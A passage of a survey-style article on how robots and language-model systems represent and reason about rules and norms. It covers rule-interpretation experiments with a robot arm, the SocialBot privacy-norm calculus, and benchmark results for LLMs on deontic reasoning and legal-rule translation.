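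Even with perfect perception, someone has to decide what "the cube may not be in the centre cell" means. It could refer to the cube's midpoint or its whole footprint, and it could apply throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest between pushes. All of these are reasonable translations of R2 into a constraint on the planner.

Waldner and colleagues scored the same episodes under each interpretation. The table shows how often each agent complied with R2:

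| Agent | Midpoint, at rest | Midpoint, whole path | Footprint, at rest | Footprint, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 35.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | 68.0% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Law-following | 97.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 65.5% |

The main results use the interpretation in the last column. The law-following agent's figure there is slightly above 64.7% because the table considers only R2. Its compliance rate varies by 32.3 percentage points across interpretations, more than the effect of perception errors.

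They rescored the episodes without rerunning them, so the table shows only how the measurement changes. An agent that enforced the midpoint interpretation while planning would probably take the cube closer to the forbidden cell, since the cube's edges could cross the line.

The right interpretation depends on the rule's purpose. If something fragile is in the centre, no part of the cube should ever touch it. If the centre only has to be free for other objects between pushes, the cube could pass through. R2 does not state its purpose, so the engineer has to choose. Waldner and colleagues observe that a legislator would never see these options while drafting the rule, because they became apparent only when someone built the environment. They propose that each rule come with the specific measurement its drafters had in mind, so that an auditor could check the engineer's choice.

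### A rule added while the robot runs

After three steps in a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell if the sign is white. They turned the sign white at the same time. This withdrew any permission to be in the centre, so a cube that had entered lawfully was now in violation.

In 152 of the 400 episodes, the cube was in the centre when this happened, and in 112 of those it had been there with permission. The arm pushed it back into a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 episodes.

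The duty to leave therefore helps with changes in the law as well as with ordinary violations. But R10 treats a cube whose permission has just ended the same as one that was never allowed in. A fairer set of rules might give the first cube a short time to leave and record a violation only if it stayed longer.

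## SocialBot and privacy wishes that change in conversation

The robot arm received a new rule mid-task, but an engineer had already written the rule in logic. People usually change their instructions in ordinary speech, often without saying which earlier instruction they are changing. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she allows it to tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. When she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them.

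SocialBot is a chat program that learns what its users like and answers other people's questions about them. Before answering a question about a user, it checks whether that user's stated wishes allow it to reply.

### Norm frames

SocialBot stores each wish as a norm frame, which has three main parts:

- **Context:** what must be true for the norm to apply.
- **Behaviour:** the kind of action the norm is about.
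- **Evaluation:** whether that action is obligatory, optional or impermissible.

Slightly shortened, the frame for the permission about Karli's husband is:

```
(context norm1 (husbandOf Karli ?hubby))
(behavior norm1
  (and (isa ?act RevealingPrescription)
       (prescriptionOf ?act Karli)
       (recipientOfInfo ?act ?hubby)))
(evaluation norm1 Optional)
```

The variable `?hubby` stands for whoever is Karli's husband. Each frame also has a time stamp.

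Two norms with incompatible evaluations can conflict in three ways when both contexts hold:

- **Direct conflict:** the behaviours are the same. "You may share my medical records" conflicts directly with "Do not share my medical records".
- **Indirect conflict:** one behaviour is a special case of the other. Telling Karli's husband about her prescriptions is one way of sharing her medical records.
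- **Intersecting conflict:** the behaviours overlap, but neither covers the other. "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" conflict only over records that would upset him.

### Which statement prevails

In defeasible deontic logic, an author lists which rule is stronger. SocialBot determines which is stronger from how broad the statements are and the order in which they were made. It treats both obligatory and optional actions as permitted. A permission prevails over a prohibition only if the prohibition covers everything the permission covers and the permission came later. Otherwise, the prohibition prevails wherever the two overlap.

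In Karli's original conversation, the ban on sharing her medical records comes first. The permission to share them with her husband is narrower and comes later, so it creates an exception. The duty to inform her children creates another for the same reason. The ban still applies to everyone else.

If Karli mentions her children first and states the general ban afterwards, SocialBot may no longer tell even her children, because the ban is later and covers the whole earlier statement.

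In a third exchange, Karli says that SocialBot may share her medical records but must not tell her husband about her prescriptions. The ban is narrower than the permission, so it prevails whichever she says first.

| Prohibition | Permission or duty | Prohibition stated first | Prohibition stated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not share my records | Tell my children my conditions | The children may know | Nobody may know |
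| Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my records | Sharing is allowed, except this | The same |
| Do not upset my husband | You may share my records | Sharing is allowed unless it upsets him | The same |

The second result in the first row is debatable. Karli may have had strangers in mind when she stated the general ban and forgotten that it would also affect her children. SocialBot could ask her, but the calculus assumes that she changed her mind.

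The rules also compare only the behaviours in two norms, not how specific their contexts are. Suppose Karli says "Do not share my records at weekends" and later "You may share my records". If the weekend is part of the first norm's context, both norms have the same behaviour and the later one prevails, even on a Saturday. An earlier ban on sharing her prescriptions would still apply after the same permission, because sharing prescriptions is a more specific behaviour than sharing records.

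### What a permission covers

In SDL, permission to share Karli's records means only that there is an acceptable way to share them. SocialBot infers that every way of sharing them is permitted unless a prohibition applies. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) presents an earlier calculus by the same researchers that does not allow this inference. In that version, obligations also remain obligations. A duty to cook is compatible with a ban on cooking vegetables, because the cook can make something else.

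The stronger inference suits a general permission, but SocialBot also applies it to duties. If SocialBot has a duty to share Karli's health conditions with her children, then it may do so by shouting across a playground, unless Karli separately prohibits that.

### Two defaults

SocialBot also needs an answer when a user has said nothing relevant. Olson and colleagues define two defaults:

- **Prohibitive closure:** an action is forbidden unless the program can derive that it is allowed.
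- **Permissive closure:** an action is allowed unless the program can derive that it is forbidden. This is the weak permission of defeasible deontic logic.

They recommend the first for sensitive actions, such as sharing personal information, and the second for simple ones, such as walking or sitting. SocialBot uses the first, so if Jan asks what Karli likes and Karli has never mentioned privacy, SocialBot does not tell him.

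The default also affects what happens when the program misses a statement. Missing a permission under prohibitive closure leads to an unnecessary refusal, while missing a prohibition under permissive closure can reveal a secret. Secrets can still leak under prohibitive closure. If Karli allows SocialBot to share her records and it misses her later exception for her husband, it will tell him about her prescriptions.

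A refusal can also reveal that SocialBot has the information requested. SocialBot looks up the answer before it checks whether it may share it, and replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing and "Sorry I can't say" if the answer is private.

### The dialogue experiment

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues. In each, one user states two preferences and two privacy norms, and another user then asks a question. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct reply is that SocialBot can't say, because the two norms overlap where Socrates asks about juice, and the prohibition prevails.

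SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. The only baseline was random guessing among five possible replies, which is very easy to beat. A program that always followed the latest statement would have been a more informative baseline.

The dialogues cover every combination of conflict type and order in the researchers' scheme, and the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. The perfect score therefore shows that the software implements the calculus, at least for simple sentences about food, drink and academic subjects, but not that the calculus matches what people mean. Each dialogue contains only two norms, so none is as long as Karli's story.

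### Duties that prompt nothing

SocialBot uses norms only to check plans it has already selected. It might select a plan to answer Jan's question, for example, and carry it out only if the norms permit it. Karli's duty to inform her children therefore never leads SocialBot to contact them. If they don't ask, SocialBot won't tell them or register a violation. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limited view of how norms guide planning.

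The calculus also has no rule for what to do after a breach. Karli could say, "If you tell my mother about my illness, you must let me know." A norm frame can represent this duty, with the disclosure as its context. But since SocialBot treats every duty as a permission, it would be allowed, but not required, to tell Karli about its mistake. The 2024 calculus would keep the duty as an obligation, but it has no special rule for breaches either.

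The study does not list breaches among its limitations. It does list the experiment's use of a single action and synthetic data, and the program's need for enough background knowledge to recognise, for example, that a prescription is a medical record. The calculus also does not cover how obligations interact with optional norms, and SocialBot cannot weigh the wishes of several people. If Karli permits SocialBot to reveal an illness that runs in the family and her sister forbids this, the calculus does not determine whose wish prevails.

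### Language models as reasoners

SocialBot understands only a constrained form of English. Large language models can handle much freer wording, so they might do the reasoning themselves or write the norms for another program to use.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on two tasks. The first has 640 items with a single premise, such as whether "It is not mandatory to shower every day" implies that skipping a shower is acceptable. The second has 480 syllogisms about norms. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples and when it contained some:

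| Model | Single premise, no examples | Single premise, examples | Syllogisms, no examples | Syllogisms, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 97.0 | 78.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 87.2 | 69.6 | 82.1 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 75.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.8 | 94.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 73.3 | 56.3 | 46.7 |

The paper reports identical syllogism scores for the two Llama models. This looks like a copying error, because a separate breakdown implies that the larger model scored about 71% without examples.

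Syllogisms with negation caused particular trouble. The premises "If Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student" do not imply that Mia is exempt from submitting assignments, since another rule may require it. An agent that made this inference could ignore a duty because one of several reasons for it was absent.

Most models also did poorly on the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted", which is axiom D of SDL. Some of these errors may be due to the benchmark itself. For example, GPT-4o answered that "You must take care of your health" does not imply "You can choose to take care of your health". This is reasonable, because "can choose to" suggests that neglecting one's health is also allowed.

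Without examples, GPT-4o also did better on single-premise items whose content agreed with common sense (94% right) than on those whose content did not (72%). This could matter for privacy, since people's wishes may be unusual.

### The effect of "must"

Words such as "must" do not always express a duty. A colleague who says "You must try the soup" is only recommending it. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that expressed no obligation. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Exaone families. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as "deontic".

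These words also influenced people, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), their average rating of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

The question may explain part of the effect, because linguists would call many sentences containing "must" deontic whether or not they state a real duty. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Exaone almost always answered no for the everyday sentences. Other models still showed the bias. Adding four worked examples and asking for reasons reduced the models' average error rate on everyday sentences from 88% to 28%.

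They also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone cannot fulfil an obligation, and asked whether compliance was still mandatory. The extra words had no consistent effect here. These scenarios come close to contrary-to-duty reasoning, but they do not test whether a model can identify what the person ought to do instead. The inference patterns in the benchmark by Ozeki and colleagues contain no contrary-to-duty norms either.

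Checking compliance requires knowing which facts could reveal a violation. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with a classic puzzle from psychology. One rule obliges a guard to unlock the door if it is sunny. To find violations, one should check the sunny days and the occasions when the guard left, but not the rainy days. Only three of nine open models, gpt-oss-120b and two Qwen3 models, answered correctly. The paper presents this item as an example of error, so the result does not indicate how often the models fail.

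### Language models as translators

If a model wrote the rules and a logic program applied them, people would still be able to inspect the encoding. This approach could also reduce the months of manual work that encoding a statute takes. Horner, Mateis and colleagues tried it on the complaint-handling rules in an Australian telecommunications code in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (2025).

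One of the best results came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 44 passages from other parts of the code. It wrote 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert's rule in both condition and conclusion. The expert encoding had 52 rules, so the model missed 16. In all the experiments, the models labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly.

Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has followed certain other clauses. One translation of this rule listed the four permissions but omitted the general ban on closing complaints. The omission does no harm if everything is forbidden by default, but if actions are allowed unless a rule forbids them, the supplier could close any complaint.

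The prompt also limited each rule to a single conclusion, which excludes chains of compensatory obligations, and did not include an instruction to produce a superiority relation, so a person would have to add both.

A mismatch with the expert's rules is not always a mistake, since the models wrote some justified rules that the expert had left out. Human experts also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After the coders agreed on a common set of terms, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%.

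### Newer models on real rules

Another way to judge an encoding is to run it on cases with known answers, since two differently worded encodings can still give the same verdict. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) does this with 6,232 tasks about American taxes, housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees. A model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into a Prolog program, which then computes the answer.

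On the hardest tax calculations, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 44.4%, by writing Prolog without worked examples. GPT-5.1 scored 44.0% the same way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.2% by answering directly. This subset has only 35 cases, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. On baggage fees, o3 scored 90.8% when it wrote Prolog with examples.

Writing Prolog more often produced no answer, because the program would not run. No answer is safer than a wrong one if the agent can pass the case to a person. But many programs ran without errors and gave the wrong result, so running without errors doesn't show that the translation is correct.

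In a follow-up, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the rules in a file that the model could search with ordinary command-line tools. GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. The open model Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. The set-up may explain some of that fall, because the researchers counted any attempt that crashed or took over ten minutes as wrong. They also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to none, so those models' scores may understate what they can do.

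Both papers report scores by area of law rather than by type of norm, so they do not show how well these models handle a duty that arises from a breach.
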